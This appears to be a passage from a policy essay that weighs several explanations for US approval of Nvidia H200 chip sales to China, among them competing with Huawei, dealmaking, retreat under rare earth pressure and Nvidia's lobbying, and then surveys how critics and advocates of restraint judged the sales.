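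Dealmaking also explains 2026 less well than 2025. The January rule stayed in place through good and bad periods in US-China relations. If Washington was trading access to the H200 for something from Beijing, it seems not to have received it. Dealmaking still works as an explanation if the deal was with Nvidia, which did have to pay.

### Three rival explanations

Supporters of the sales usually defend them as a way to compete. ITIF argued that exports would move money from Chinese chipmakers to American ones, pay for research into the next generation of chips and keep China's leading AI firms on American technology. Mark Dalton, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*, said controls give Chinese companies "an imperative" to make their own chips. They would then build those chips into AI systems in China and in the countries that buy Chinese technology.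 This reasoning explains why officials chose the H200, which is good enough to tempt Huawei's customers but a generation behind the best American chip.

The aim of making Chinese firms depend on Nvidia does not explain the tariff. ITIF thought the 25 percent charge undermined the purpose, since it takes money from the companies that are supposed to outspend Huawei. Encouraging that dependence would also have meant trying to make the supply look reliable, but Washington's sudden changes in 2025 made it look unreliable. Chris McGuire found it paradoxical that the administration was using tariffs to bring factories home while helping China build AI data centres, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls the "factories of the future".

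Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* made the more cautious market argument that, if AI was not about to make a decisive leap, strict controls would mostly deprive American firms of a huge market. It relied partly on a claim that AI progress had plateaued, which has not held up.

Other observers think Washington backed down. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, wrote that China's rare earth controls had "spooked" the administration into a "tech détente", which might give up long-term advantage for short-term stability. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) also blamed fear of trade disruption and noted that the United States got little in return. On the day of one announcement about TikTok's sale, China put six more American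 companies on its restricted lists, three of them for business with Taiwan's military. ChinaFile saw a pattern of "a lot of giving by Washington and tough responses from Beijing".

Retreat and accommodation can look identical from outside, since in both a government concedes to avoid trouble. They differ in whether the government would have conceded without the threat. Without it, Washington probably would not have conceded on the H20, at least not that summer. But Trump's refusal to sell the Blackwell chip, only weeks after China had announced its widest rare earth controls, is a serious problem for the retreat explanation. Washington gave up the Affiliates Rule instead. It may still have been retreating, but it chose what to give up and withheld the chip China's AI companies would have valued most.

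Pressure could still have influenced the H200 decision indirectly, since China could bring back its suspended October controls. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations thought Beijing had learned that the United States would back down "under pressure or for expedience". In the reported deliberations, however, officials did not mention avoiding another confrontation as a reason to approve the chip.

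The last explanation is Nvidia's influence. Rhodium Group wrote that the company had gone from the chief target of American technology controls to their "chief influencer". Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* says the H200 approval followed continued campaigning by Huang and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser.

Nvidia's lobbying did not prevent the H20 ban, the Blackwell refusal or the tariff. AMD got much the same treatment without a comparable campaign, which suggests the policy was about American AI chips generally. Huang's influence is clearest in the timing of decisions that others already had reasons to make.

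These explanations overlap considerably. Huang argued for sales as a way to compete with Huawei, so an official he had persuaded would have said the same things as one who had reached that view independently. Rare earth pressure gave China something to trade, so an exchange of chips for magnets would fit both retreat and dealmaking. The table lists evidence that could distinguish the explanations, but most of it is not public.

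| Explanation | Easily confused with | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | Retreat | Officials discussing the sales as a way to lower the risk of conflict; concessions continuing after the threat had passed |
| Dealmaking | Retreat; influence of Nvidia | Negotiating records that put a price on each chip; approvals that stopped when payment stopped |
| Plan to compete | Influence of Nvidia | A chip limit that officials set from estimates of Huawei's output and changed when those estimates changed |
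| Retreat under pressure | Accommodation; dealmaking | Chip controls that loosened when minerals ran short and tightened as American supplies grew |
| Influence of Nvidia | Plan to compete | Officials' recommendations that changed after meetings with Huang; refusals for rival firms in the same position |

Events since the approval are a partial test of the plan to compete. Huawei apparently fell well short of the forecast that had helped justify H200 sales to China. Officials following Huawei closely should have asked whether those sales were still necessary, but the rule did not change. They may have had better information, or been reluctant to reverse themselves again.

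The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres also fits poorly with several explanations. Tightening controls just before a summit is hard to explain as accommodation or retreat, and the rule threatened some of Nvidia's customers. Yet the administration left the H200 policy alone, which supports the view that different officials were pursuing different policies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had identified the same problem in January, when BIS opened the way for the H200 while interest in limiting remote access to similar chips was growing in Congress. It described the two developments as sending "mixed signals" about US goals.

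### How restrainers and critics judged the sales

Advocates of restraint were not quick to call the chip sales an example of it. Graefrath praises Trump's instincts, but names Taiwan and Ukraine as the two cases in which Trump has been willing to accommodate a rival. The article came out in August 2026, more than eight months after the H200 approval. It discusses chips mainly because of TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and Graefrath wants the United States to depend less on foreign supply. The Quincy Institute's paper predates the sales, but they would meet few of its requirements. The two governments had reached no understanding on which chips China could buy, and China had not promised to change its technology policy in return.

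Critics of the sales disagreed about what had gone wrong. Horowitz thought the administration had become too soft on China, and that one side was winning its internal debate over how to view Beijing. Reinsch objected mainly to the payment, and doubted that selling or withholding chips would change China's plans to develop its own. Brookings reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the New York Times the H200 decision was "nuts". Liu thought a truce could not end the rivalry because trust had collapsed.

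One could oppose the sales and still want better relations with China. Biden met Xi in Bali in November 2022, about five weeks after BIS issued its first general rule on AI chips, so his administration evidently thought it could restrict chips and talk to China at the same time. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, regretted in June 2025 that the two countries had wasted a third of their 90-day tariff truce on new disputes. But she also warned that bargaining over export controls would be unprecedented and had "opened a door" for China to demand more of it. She said this a month before the H20 returned, and she objected to the bargaining rather than to the sale of any particular chip.

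Michael Brenes, a historian at Yale, is sceptical that deals calm rivalries. *The Transactional Trap* (Brenes, 2026) describes countries quickly adopting a transactional foreign policy that China pioneered, and its subtitle warns that such dealmaking "can sow violence". Restrainers also have reason to worry about dealmaking, because they want each side to know what the other will do. Washington banned a chip in April, promised in July to allow its sale and taxed it in August, which gave Beijing very little to rely on.
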